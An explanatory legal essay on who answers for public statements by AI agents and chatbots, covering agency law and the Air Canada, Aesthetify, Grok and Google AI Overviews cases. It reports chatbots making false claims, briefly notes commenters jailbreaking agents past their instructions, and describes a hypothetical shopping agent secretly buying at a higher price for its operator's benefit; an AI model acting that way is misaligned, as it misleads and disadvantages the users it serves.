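# AI agents that speak in public for a person or organisation, and who answers for what they say

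## How an AI agent comes to speak for someone, and who could be answerable

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions in a repeating loop. Some agents book travel or write software. Others speak in public by reading what people write on a social platform, composing replies and publishing them in the name of a person, a company or a project. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a busy owner who gives the software materials for a new product and tells it to write posts about the product and publish them on seven platforms over two weeks. That instruction doesn't require the owner to read any of the posts before they are published.

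If one of those posts is false, or promises a price the owner never approved, someone outside the business may lose money or reputation and look for someone to hold responsible. That could be the business, whoever set up the software, the company that made the model or the service that displayed the words. Few statutes settle this, so courts mostly apply much older rules about representatives, carelessness and injury to reputation. How those rules apply depends a good deal on how the software runs and whether anyone reads the text before publication.

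### From a comment to a published reply

A language model on its own only takes in text and returns text. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) lists what developers add to turn it into an agent: a method for breaking a goal into steps, an external store that works as memory, and tools. Most of the tools connect the model to other software through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are fixed sets of requests that one program can send to another. To publish a post, the program sends a request containing the text and an account's credentials, and the platform displays the text under that account's name.

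Take a bicycle shop that uses an agent to answer comments. A typical run goes like this:

1. A timer goes off, say every ten minutes, or the platform sends a notice that someone has mentioned the shop.
2. The program requests the new comments through the API and drops those it has already handled.
3. It assembles a prompt. At the top stands the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the commenter never sees (answer for the shop, be friendly, do not discuss competitors). Below it come stored notes, such as prices and earlier exchanges, and then the comment itself.
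4. The model returns a draft reply, usually in the form of a request to use the posting tool with a particular text, or it returns a decision to stay silent.
5. The surrounding program carries out the request and the platform publishes the reply.
6. The program stores a record of what it did and waits. Any response to the reply arrives as a new comment, and the cycle starts again.

The operator writes the instructions but none of the replies, and no set of instructions covers every comment that might come in. The stranger's comment also goes into the same prompt as the shop's instructions, so a commenter can sometimes word it to make the model override those instructions, which is called jailbreaking.

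Human review fits most naturally between steps 4 and 5, where the draft waits in a queue until a person approves, edits or discards it. A looser version holds back only certain drafts, such as those that mention a price or a named individual, and posts the rest at once. Alternatively, a person can read the replies after publication and delete the bad ones, which limits the damage but doesn't help people who have already read them. AutoGPT, an early agent, asked for the user's consent before certain actions, but Kolt recounts that its developers meant to relax that requirement step by step. The pressure to relax review is understandable, since a shop that has to read every reply saves little work, and an employee who approves several hundred drafts a day may stop reading them closely. Kolt also cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price on the circularity of relying on humans to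 check systems built to outperform them.

If nobody reviews the reply before the agent posts it, the first person to read it is a member of the audience. The shop's owner knows what the agent is for, and perhaps what it said last week, but does not know about this particular reply. This causes much of the legal difficulty, because several of the relevant rules depend on what somebody knew, approved or should have checked.

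### Five parties and three kinds of account

The *principal* is the person or organisation in whose name or interest the agent speaks, here the bicycle shop. The *operator* sets the agent up, gives it instructions and keeps it running. That may be the shop's owner, an employee or an outside marketing firm. The *provider* makes the model or the agent product, and the *platform* is the service on which the words appear. The *audience* is the commenter and everyone else who reads the reply, which may or may not include the person the reply is about. The *account holder* is the registered owner of the account, usually the principal or the operator.

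A company can fill several of these roles or share one with other companies. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper under review for a 2026 machine-learning conference, divides the provider's side into the firm that trains the model, the firm that hosts it and adds system instructions, and the developer who adds further prompts. The user then adds their own instructions. So if the shop's agent writes that a rival sells stolen bicycles, an outsider who sees only the reply can't tell whether the fault lies in the training, a developer's instruction to be provocative, the shop's careless notes or a commenter's bait.

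The account an agent uses determines what an outsider sees. An agent can have its own account, with a separate name and profile, as the MJ Rathbun agent did while its operator stayed anonymous. It can write from the principal's account without any label, so that readers assume the owner wrote the words, as when Meta's Muse answered buyers as if it were the seller. Or it can write from the principal's account with its replies labelled as machine-written, as is done on the Chinese platform Weibo for replies on behalf of influencers.

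Agency law, which deals with representatives, has categories that partly fit these cases. As Desai and Riedl explain, a principal is *disclosed* when the other side knows that a representative is acting for someone and knows who that is, *unidentified* when the other side knows that the representative is acting for someone but not who, and *undisclosed* when the other side doesn't know that the representative is acting for anyone. When the principal in a contract is unidentified or undisclosed, the representative also becomes a party to the contract, since the other side had nobody else to rely on. A labelled reply from the shop's account resembles the disclosed case. An agent with its own account and no named owner resembles one of the other two, but the other side can't sue the representative, because it is a program and not a person.

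Readers of the unlabelled account know that it belongs to the shop, but not that nobody there wrote the reply or perhaps even read it. They may therefore assume that more care went into it than did. Rules that protect people against hidden principals were not made for cases where the representative is hidden instead.

### The legal ideas

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. The Restatement is a summary of American judge-made law written by judges, practitioners and scholars. It does not have the force of a statute, but American courts give it great weight. Some of the ideas that matter for the bicycle shop come from agency law, and the others come from the law of civil wrongs.

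| Idea | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The principal has told the representative to act, expressly or by implication | The owner's settings instruct the agent to offer 10% off after a late delivery |
| Apparent authority | The principal's own conduct leads outsiders reasonably to believe that the representative may act | The shop invites customers to ask its assistant for a quote, and one accepts the price |
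| Ratification | The principal learns of an unauthorised act and knowingly keeps the benefit | The owner finds out that the agent promised free repairs, and keeps the money from the resulting sales |
| Negligence | Someone with a duty to take reasonable care fails to do so, and loss follows | The owner ignores complaints about the agent's brake-fitting advice, and a rider crashes |
| Vicarious liability | One person answers for another person's wrong without being at fault | The shop pays for the carelessness of the employee who ran the agent |
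| Attribution | The law treats a statement as that of a particular person or company | A court treats the agent's reply as the shop's own words |
| Defamation | A false statement of fact about someone reaches a third person, with fault on the speaker's side and harm to reputation | The agent tells followers that a named rival sells stolen bicycles, and customers leave the rival |

The law firm FKKS suggests that a user's command or configuration could show that an AI agent has express authority, and that implied authority might arise if the user regularly lets the agent do a kind of task without stepping in. If that is right, a user who lets the agent's replies go out unread for months is gradually widening its authority.

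Apparent authority, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls ostensible authority, does not depend on what the owner privately wanted. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a case that shows its limits. A man bought scrap railcars from the railway company CSX, using an e-mail address at the domain of a firm named Recovery Express, where he held no position. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and CSX sued the firm. The court held that an e-mail address shows some association with a company but no power to commit it to a purchase, since otherwise a night watchman with a company address could sign the same contracts as the president. DeMott compares this with an older case about Thomas Edison's record company, whose representative hired singers on ordinary terms despite private instructions to offer only conditional pay. The company had to honour his terms because it had put him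 in a position where singers would naturally assume he could hire them in the usual way. An agent that answers questions about prices from a shop's official account looks more like Edison's representative. A hobbyist's bot that only mentions a company in its profile has even less apparent authority than the man with the e-mail address, because the belief that it can act for the company has to trace back to something the company itself did.

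*Vicarious liability and attribution.* Vicarious liability depends more on control than on money. In *Batzel v. Smith*, which DeMott also discusses, a woman sued over a mailing-list message that accused her of owning looted paintings. She also sued a sponsor that had given the website's operator $8,000. The judges agreed that the sponsor was not liable for the operator's acts because it had no right to control what the operator published. Funding an agent or hoping to profit from its posts therefore does not by itself make someone its principal.

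In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, published a statement in 2026 on how existing law applies to harm from AI. The statement does not bind courts. According to Stevens & Bolton's summary, the taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. Pinsent Masons reported that, under the draft statement, an employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. Liability for a false statement by an AI depends on whether the statement can be attributed to a legal person. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, the taskforce's test is that liability may arise where a legal person has adopted the AI's statement, authorised it or held it out as its own. An unlabelled reply from a company's account is close to the plainest example of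 holding out. The effect of labelling the reply as AI-written is less clear, because readers then know that a machine wrote it, but the company has still chosen to publish it under its name.

A claimant in negligence has to show a duty of care, a breach of it and a loss that the breach caused. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* reports what the taskforce considers relevant when an AI system has acted autonomously: its capabilities and limits, how much autonomy it had, and how much supervision somebody exercised or should have exercised. A court can therefore examine the decision to leave out human review in its own right, though leaving it out will not always be careless. A reply about opening hours needs less checking than one about brakes or a named person. FKKS expects the standard to change as practice matures, so that light oversight which seems reasonable now may later count as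 negligent.

In defamation, the fault requirement is hard to apply to statements made by an AI agent. When the subject is a public figure, American law requires "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. For private individuals, negligence is generally enough. An operator who never saw the sentence did not know it was false, and courts in the older cases never had to decide whether it was reckless to let a program post unread. In English law, the claimant must also show that the statement caused serious harm, which requires evidence of its actual impact, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*.

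### Why a program is not an agent in law

An AI agent is not an "agent" in the Restatement's sense. Under section 1.04, a principal or agent must be a "person", which means an individual, an organisation, a government body or some other entity that can hold rights and incur obligations. According to a comment on that section, which Kolt quotes, at present "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter (its chief drafter), compares the program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. The definition of agency also requires consent, which a program cannot give.

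In practice, this mostly works against the user. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee had gone off on a "frolic", outside the scope of the job. According to DeMott, a user has no such excuse when a program malfunctions, even in ways the user did not anticipate. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt cites, makes the related argument that agency law would help least when software does something unexpected, which is when it is most needed. A principal does not answer for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so users could escape liability in those cases if the software were treated as a true agent.

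Whether an AI program can be a legal agent is not entirely settled. Kolt points out that the Restatement's words "at present" leave room for change, and that it cites only one article in support, although several scholars had argued the opposite. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, for instance, think the case for applying agency law to programs grows stronger as they become more autonomous. A company that supplies AI is a legal person, so it can be an agent under the existing definition. In *Mobley v. Workday*, FKKS reports, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, was an agent of the employers who used it.

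In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) accept that software is not a human agent and warn against talking as if it were. They still draw on agency law because it reflects several centuries of experience with representatives, and they find in it two duties that computer scientists had largely neglected.

One is *loyalty*. A human agent must act for the principal's benefit and may not take a secret profit. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent whose user wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets what they asked for and may never learn of the cheaper offer. The system prompt makes this technically simple, because OpenAI's published specification of February 2025 ranked the platform's instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the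 user's. The same conflict can arise when an agent writes on someone's behalf. An agent that a platform supplies to its sellers could write replies that keep a buyer on the platform when the seller would rather close the sale by telephone.

The other is *disclosure* of the principal. Human agents have a reason to say whom they represent, because otherwise they may have to perform the contract themselves. Since a program doesn't face that liability, Riedl and Desai want developers to train models to disclose the principal, as part of the honesty they already try to instil. Their later article adds that software has an advantage over people here, because engineers can build a requirement into a system in a way that makes it hard to violate.

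Riedl and Desai base their confidence largely on online shopping, where a seller's API requires an identity and a means of payment before a transaction can proceed. Most public speech has no such check, because posting a comment is free and involves no bank. They concede that harm can occur where an API requires neither identity nor financial authentication, as is the case for many social media accounts.

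### No assets and no intentions

A serious objection to the whole analogy is that agency law controls representatives through what they can lose, and a program has nothing to lose. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that software cannot be liable without assets or bodily freedom. Nor can it give undivided loyalty to one principal, because trainers, hosts, developers and users all shape what it does. Kolt adds that penalties correct bad motives, whereas an AI agent often fails for lack of competence. Giving the program its own money would not help. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, notes that a program with resources to protect would have the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to prevent. And if liability depends on a state of mind and the program has none, a person might avoid liability by having the program speak for them.

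The objection counts against punishing software, but much less against rules for the people who use it. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that the law presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold those who design, maintain and deploy it to an objective standard of care. In response to concerns about free speech, they argue that courts look into a speaker's actual state of mind because the fear of lawsuits might silence people with something worthwhile to say, and that a program feels no such fear. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that legal intent has never simply described someone's inner life, and that existing doctrines can already attribute a program's conduct to identifiable human principals.

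This seems the better argument, though it is incomplete. The users Ayres and Balkin have in mind decide whether to publish a given output and ought to verify it first. When a program posts without review, nobody makes that decision. The duty of care then has to attach to the earlier choice to let the program post unread, and it is harder to say what reasonable care would have been at that stage. California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A claimant must still prove the rest of the case and identify the right defendant.

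Identifying the operator can be the hardest part. Gervais and Nay write of *identifiable* principals, but the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), describes agents that publish without human approval at the time, and sometimes with no identifiable human in the position of responsibility. A duty of care on the operator is of little use to the bicycle shop's rival if no one can trace the agent beyond a username.

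## Air Canada and Aesthetify, two businesses held to what their chatbots said

When a company puts a chatbot on its own website, it is clear who operates it. Air Canada and Aesthetify, a German beauty practice, both did this, and their chatbots gave false answers that no employee had written. Both businesses argued that they were not responsible for the answers, and both lost. Their chatbots only responded to questions that visitors typed on the site, so they were simpler than an agent that looks for comments and publishes replies. The legal problem is much the same, though, because each business chose to let software speak to the public in its name without human review.

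### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about the airline's reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate with a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". This was wrong, and the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to another page of the site that excluded requests made after the journey.

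Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day for C$794.98 and a return ticket five days later for C$845.38. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the call covered claiming it afterwards. Moffatt applied on November 17, well within the 90 days. In February 2023, after months of e-mails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon but no refund.

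Moffatt brought a claim without a lawyer and without naming a legal ground for it. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, identified the ground as negligent misrepresentation, which means causing someone a loss by carelessly giving them false information. The claim has five parts:

1. *A duty of care.* Air Canada owed one because it was a service provider and Moffatt was its customer.
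2. *An untrue or misleading statement.* The airline's own webpage contradicted the chatbot.
3. *Negligence.* Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. *Reasonable reliance.* Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
5. *Loss.* Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

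The argument that made the case famous was only a small part of it. Air Canada submitted that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The BBC later attributed those words to the airline, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), a staff analysis for the state's senators, repeated the BBC's version. Rivers called the submission remarkable and replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", all of which was the airline's responsibility. The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had counted as a representative, because companies often answer for what their human representatives tell customers, as Thomas Edison's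 record company did.

The finding of negligence rests on less evidence than one might expect. Rivers cited no evidence about how the airline had tested the chatbot or how often it made mistakes. Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it was, and the conversation took place a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The airline's main answer was that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A company with test results and a record of corrections would have had more to say on this point. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not file them, so that defence failed too.

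Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between the C$1,630.36 Moffatt had paid and the C$979.48 the two flights should have cost. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. The fares, charges and taxes listed in the decision give a difference C$20 larger, because two of its sums are each off by C$10.

The parties can enforce the order through the Provincial Court, but other decision-makers need not follow the decision. In a separate housing dispute, a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal described its earlier decisions as "not binding", though persuasive. The tribunal works online and hears small claims up to C$5,000, and the Government of British Columbia's *Civil Resolution Tribunal Act* page presents it as a way to settle disputes without a lawyer. Rivers decided this case on written submissions alone. According to the Provincial Court of British Columbia's *Claims up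 to $5,000*, a judge can take a claim away from the tribunal when the issue is important enough to need a precedent, but no judge did so here.

Lawyers have read the decision differently. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of private-law scholars, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as both a milestone and an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. These views are compatible. The result is what one would expect from ordinary principles, but Air Canada hardly argued its case, so Rivers never had to address a good version of the defence.

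### Three specialist titles

Aesthetify GmbH, the defendant in the German case, was better prepared than Air Canada. It offers minimally invasive beauty treatments, and its two managing directors, who work there as doctors, appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". On April 3, 2025, the chatbot on the company's website received three questions about their qualifications. It answered that they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, then in aesthetic treatments, and ended each answer with an offer to book an appointment. In Germany a specialist (*Facharzt*) is a doctor who has completed recognised further training in a field and passed an examination. Neither man had done so, and two of the three titles do not exist.

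A week later the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent a warning letter, in which it asked for €260 in costs and a signed promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claims. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and had it changed before using it again. The changes were a prompt instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word *Facharzt*, and a filter that removed the word from the chatbot's answers. The company admitted the statements were false and called them a regrettable technical oversight, but it did not sign the promise or pay the costs.

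The association sued in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, which ruled in its favor on May 12, 2026. *A chatbot gone astray*, a commentary by the law firm Härting, explains that German law sends consumer-protection suits of this type straight to a higher regional court, so the Hamm court was not reviewing a lower court's decision.

Aesthetify's defence, as recorded in the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, went well beyond Air Canada's. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously on the basis of statistical probabilities, so no human had decided what any particular answer would say. It also argued that it could not have foreseen the error, and that nobody could establish whether the wording of the question, faulty training data or a missing safeguard had caused it. A contractor had built the chatbot and, according to Aesthetify, had trained it only on the company's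 own web texts and frequently asked questions, none of which contained a false statement about the directors' qualifications. If that is true, the chatbot generated false information even though the operator had supplied correct information.

Germany's Unfair Competition Act prohibits misleading commercial practices, including deceptive claims about a trader's qualifications, when they could lead consumers to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A commercial practice is a person's *conduct* in favour of a business that is closely connected with selling its goods or services. The main dispute was therefore whether the chatbot's answers were Aesthetify's conduct.

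The judges held that conduct includes the use of technical means. They relied on a 2021 ruling in which the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, attributed the output of an online contract generator to the company behind it, although no human helped produce the individual contracts. The generator assembled passages that people had written in advance. The judges accepted that the chatbot might differ in this respect, but they did not think this mattered. Both programs handled requests without human involvement, but in each case a company had decided to use the program and how it would operate. It was therefore no defence that nobody could reconstruct how the chatbot had reached a particular answer (the "black box" problem).

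The judges also found that Aesthetify had enough control over the chatbot. The company had easily stopped the false answers after the warning letter, so it evidently had decisive influence over what the chatbot told people. This reasoning does not unfairly burden a company that corrected its mistake promptly, because Aesthetify could already change the instructions before the repair, and leaving the false answers online would hardly have put it in a better position. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the court would have held the company responsible even if the chatbot had used only correct data.

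Aesthetify also relied on case law under which a business only has to take precautions that are possible and reasonable. The judges replied that those rules apply to businesses that create opportunities for other people to break the law, such as an online marketplace whose sellers mislead buyers. A chatbot is not another person, so the infringement was Aesthetify's own. The judges also said the company would have lost even under the more lenient rules. It knew that people considering cosmetic procedures are very likely to ask whether the doctor is a specialist, since it advertised the specialist titles of other doctors on its staff, and it could have installed the same safeguards before launch.

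Finally, the company argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and therefore check their answers. The judges knew of no general experience to support this. They thought that many people place particular trust in a computer's answer because they consider machines less prone to error than humans, and that a company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected its customers to distrust it. The judges cited no research on how far people trust chatbots, so this part of their reasoning rests on their own sense of how consumers behave.

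The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the three claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. It also ordered the company to pay the €260 and the costs of the case. The defendant was the company, although DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the doctors as held liable. The doctors face a personal sanction only if the company breaches the order and the court imposes detention, which its managing directors would have to serve. The court gave leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the questions were new, and the judgment was not final as of June 2026.

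### Whether care would have helped

Suppose Aesthetify had tested its chatbot on a thousand likely questions and found no errors, and it had given the false answers the next day. That testing would be a serious defence in a negligence case like Moffatt's. It would not have changed the main reasoning in Hamm, which was that the answers were the company's own commercial practice and were misleading, so the company had to stop.

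The German rule is easier to accept because the association wanted an order to stop, which takes no money from a company that complies. Even the threatened fines apply only to culpable breaches. Moffatt wanted compensation, so he had to show that he had relied on the answer and suffered a loss. The association had done neither, and no patient had to give evidence. However, a patient who chose the practice because of a title that doesn't exist gets nothing from the Hamm judgment and would need a separate claim.

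DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving towards "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for chatbots on their own websites, meaning liable even without fault. This fits the Hamm judgment reasonably well, though that judgment concerned an order to stop. It overstates the law in *Moffatt*, where Rivers applied a standard of reasonable care. But it is close to what happened to Air Canada, because Rivers found carelessness on little more than a wrong answer and the airline's failure to justify it. If other tribunals infer negligence as readily, the fault requirement will protect careful companies less than it appears to.

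Both cases suggest that a company is unlikely to avoid responsibility just by labelling its chatbot "AI". The parties in *Moffatt* implicitly agreed that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, and Rivers still found it reasonable to rely on the answer. The Hamm judges rejected the argument that the public discounts what chatbots say. A specific warning next to the answer, such as a notice that only the fares page is binding, might protect the company better, but neither decision dealt with one.

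### What AB 316 rules out and what it leaves

California has banned this defence by statute. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, defendants cannot argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Legislative staff did not think the bill changed much. Senate staff found no defendant who had succeeded with the argument, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) called the defence theoretical, adding that it did not appear to have been used in California and was unlikely to succeed there. The bill's sponsors wanted to settle the point in advance so that injured people would not have to wait decades for the courts to do it.

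The industry group TechNet objected that the bill would create strict liability. The committee's staff answered that it left the basis of liability as it was. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also feared that courts might exclude *any* evidence about how an AI system had behaved. In September 2025 the Senate added a clause to clarify this, and the final text preserves several ways for a defendant to respond:

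- *Causation.* The defendant can show that the AI's output did not lead to the loss. If a bicycle shop's agent gives wrong advice about brakes, but the rider never followed it and crashed on ice, the shop can prove that.
- *Foreseeability.* The defendant can offer evidence that nobody could reasonably have anticipated this kind of harm.
- *Comparative fault.* The defendant can show that someone else was partly to blame, so that the court divides responsibility between them. The shop might point to a provider that changed the model without notice, or to a rider who ignored an obvious defect.
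- *Any other affirmative defence.* These are defences that a defendant has to raise and prove, such as that the claimant sued too late.

Under AB 316, a defendant can't argue that the AI acted by itself, but can still argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do, even though both claims can describe the same event. An earlier analysis by the Assembly's judiciary committee, quoted by the privacy committee's staff, had presented the bill as a way to shut out the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably. The final text is narrower, because it expressly allows evidence on foreseeability. Air Canada's argument, as Rivers understood it, would fail under AB 316. Aesthetify could not have argued that the chatbot's autonomy excused it, but it could have offered evidence that it had supplied only correct data and had no reason to expect the error. A Californian court would then have to decide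 how foreseeable it is that a chatbot will invent facts. Since language models are now widely known to do this, the evidence might not help much unless the particular error was very unusual.

AB 316 also does not resolve a question raised by the privacy committee's staff: how lawsuits that require intent, including those for defamation, would work when an AI is the source of the harm. An operator sued for defamation can still deny fault by saying that they never saw the post.

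### From the company's website to a public reply

DLA Piper limits its conclusion to chatbots on companies' own websites, and as of June 2026 it knew of no similar decision by an American court. A Hamburg court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false claim on the social platform X about a German association, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). How far the reasoning in the Air Canada and Aesthetify cases extends to statements on social platforms depends on which case one follows.

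Rivers's main point was that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. A reply on X or Facebook isn't, but that difference seems superficial when the reply comes from the company's official account, because customers have the same reason to believe it. The duty of care is a bigger obstacle to applying the decision to these replies, because Rivers derived it from the relationship between a service provider and its customer. Someone who asks the bicycle shop's account about a refund and loses money because the answer is wrong is in much the same position as Moffatt. A stranger who reads the exchange a month later and acts on it has a weaker claim to that relationship, even though the shop published the reply for everyone to read. A rival whom the agent accuses of selling stolen bicycles has no such relationship with the shop and would have to sue for defamation, which the Canadian tribunal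 has no power to hear.

The Hamm reasoning applies more easily to other settings, because it depends on who started the software and could influence it, wherever the words appear. The judges mentioned social bots, programs that post on social platforms, when they said that an operator's use of AI counts as its own commercial practice. They said this in passing, in a judgment that may yet be overturned, but it follows from their test. A shop that writes an agent's instructions and lets it answer questions about its bicycles on Facebook is in nearly the same position as Aesthetify. By contrast, if the platform merely displays the shop's replies, it resembles the marketplace in the judges' example, which has to take reasonable precautions against other people's infringements.

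The German test applies only to conduct connected with selling something, so it would not cover a hobbyist's agent that argues about politics or software. It also requires sufficient influence. A small trader who switches on a ready-made assistant, and cannot see or edit its instructions, could argue that they had no way to change the prompt or add a keyword filter, as Aesthetify did. A court might find it enough that the trader started the assistant and can turn it off, but the Hamm judges had much stronger evidence of control.

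They also left open whether a company is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a loaded question. The questions about Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick were neutral, so the issue did not arise. It matters far more on a public platform, where commenters have an audience and may enjoy getting a company's account to write something outrageous. The shop could say that the commenter caused the falsehood and, in California, offer this as evidence of comparative fault. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint from the commenter, but it is much less convincing against a rival whom the reply defames or a customer who sees only the reply and believes it.

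## Grok's replies on X, and when a false statement is the company's own

Air Canada's and Aesthetify's chatbots answered questions about their owners' businesses on their owners' websites. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users' posts on X from its own account, @grok. These replies can be about anyone. When one is false, the person it harms is often someone who took no part in the conversation, rather than a customer who relied on the answer, as Moffatt did.

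### The reply about Campact

On August 6, 2025, @grok replied in German to a user's post with a list of institutions that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included three environmental groups, an energy think tank and Campact, a German association that runs political campaigns. According to the reply, which cited the television news programme *Tagesschau* and parliamentary reports, Campact got a high share of its money from federal funds. LG Hamburg (2025), the Hamburg Regional Court's order of September 23, does not include the user's question, so it doesn't show whether the user mentioned Campact.

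Campact said that it received no state money, directly or indirectly. It asked for a preliminary injunction, a fast, provisional order to stop. The judges first held that a German court could hear the case, because the reply appeared under a German post, was written in German for German users and was about a German association. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that they did not rely on the mere fact that people in Germany can use X and Grok.

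They then treated the claim about state funding as untrue without taking evidence on Campact's finances. Because the claim was damaging in its context, German law required xAI to show that it was true. The company had a chance to respond but submitted nothing on the point.

The judges dealt with attribution in only a few sentences. They held that xAI, as the account's operator, had to answer for the posts even though an AI writes them. They saw no reason to think that X users discount the posts because of this, and thought users would give them particular weight because Grok describes its own statements as based on facts. By presenting the statements on the account, xAI had "at any rate" made them its own (*zu eigen gemacht*), a phrase German courts use when someone visibly takes responsibility for content that may have come from elsewhere. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether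 the text was xAI's own from the start. This standard is close to the UK taskforce's test of adopting a statement or holding it out as one's own.

The order forbids xAI to make or spread the claim. Each breach could lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or detention. xAI must also pay the costs. The order is a weaker guide to other cases than a full judgment. The judges decided without an oral hearing because the reply was still online, and nobody argued xAI's side on whether the claim was true. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, xAI could still challenge the injunction, and only a judgment in the main proceedings could set a precedent. The published order lists its finality as "unknown".

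### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Eight months later, a court considered the question more fully, this time in a case that the defendant contested. Google shows "AI Overviews", summaries that a language model writes from web pages, above some of its search results. In January 2026, two searches combining the name of a Munich publisher with the German word for "scam" produced overviews that began with "Yes". They called the publisher dubious, accused it of subscription traps and unjustified bills, and advised readers what to do. The model had mixed in information about other companies unconnected to the publisher.

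The publisher and its subsidiary sent Google a warning letter on February 2. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that e-mail address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On February 10, a search still produced largely similar text. Later overviews no longer contained the accusations and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with one of the dubious companies.

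Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information automatically. If so, it would have the protection that the Federal Court of Justice gave search engines in 2018, under which they have to act only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. That court had reasoned that a search engine has no contact with the authors of the pages it lists and cannot check them all, and that people could not make sensible use of the internet without it. In LG München I (2026), a judgment of May 28, the judges of the Munich Regional Court found that the overviews differed from search results in several ways:

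- *Wording and structure.* The overview answered the question with "Yes", listed the features of the supposed scam and gave advice. None of the linked pages had presented the matter like this.
- *New claims.* No linked page connected the publishers with the dubious companies. The source listed first was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers at all.
- *Control.* Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms.
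- *Ability to check.* Google could compare the overview with the pages behind it without contacting their authors.
- *Necessity.* People can find their way around the internet with ordinary search results, so the reason for protecting search engines did not extend to the summaries.

The judges concluded that the overviews were Google's own statements. That made Google a direct infringer, which under German law means that its own conduct caused the harm and that a court can order it to stop regardless of fault. For the same reason, Google could not use the protection that the European Union's Digital Services Act gives to companies that host other people's content.

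The judges gave most weight to the new claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, because the websites had never made the accusation. That argument is weaker when an overview accurately repeats a false accusation from a web page, since the victim can then sue the page's author. The judges also held Google responsible for claims based on customer reviews, but stressed that the overview had put them into new words, so a case about a faithful summary could turn out differently.

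The judgment is also less strict than the term "direct infringer" suggests. The judges thought it might be enough for Google to check an overview only after a complaint. They did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained by e-mail and through the form, and Google had still not compared the overview with its sources.

The later changes to the overviews did not help Google, because it had not signed a binding promise and nobody could rule out that its algorithms would produce the accusations again. The same difficulty applies to Grok. After the Hamburg order, it correctly answered a question from heise online about Campact's funding, but it composes each reply afresh, so one correct answer is little evidence that the next will be correct.

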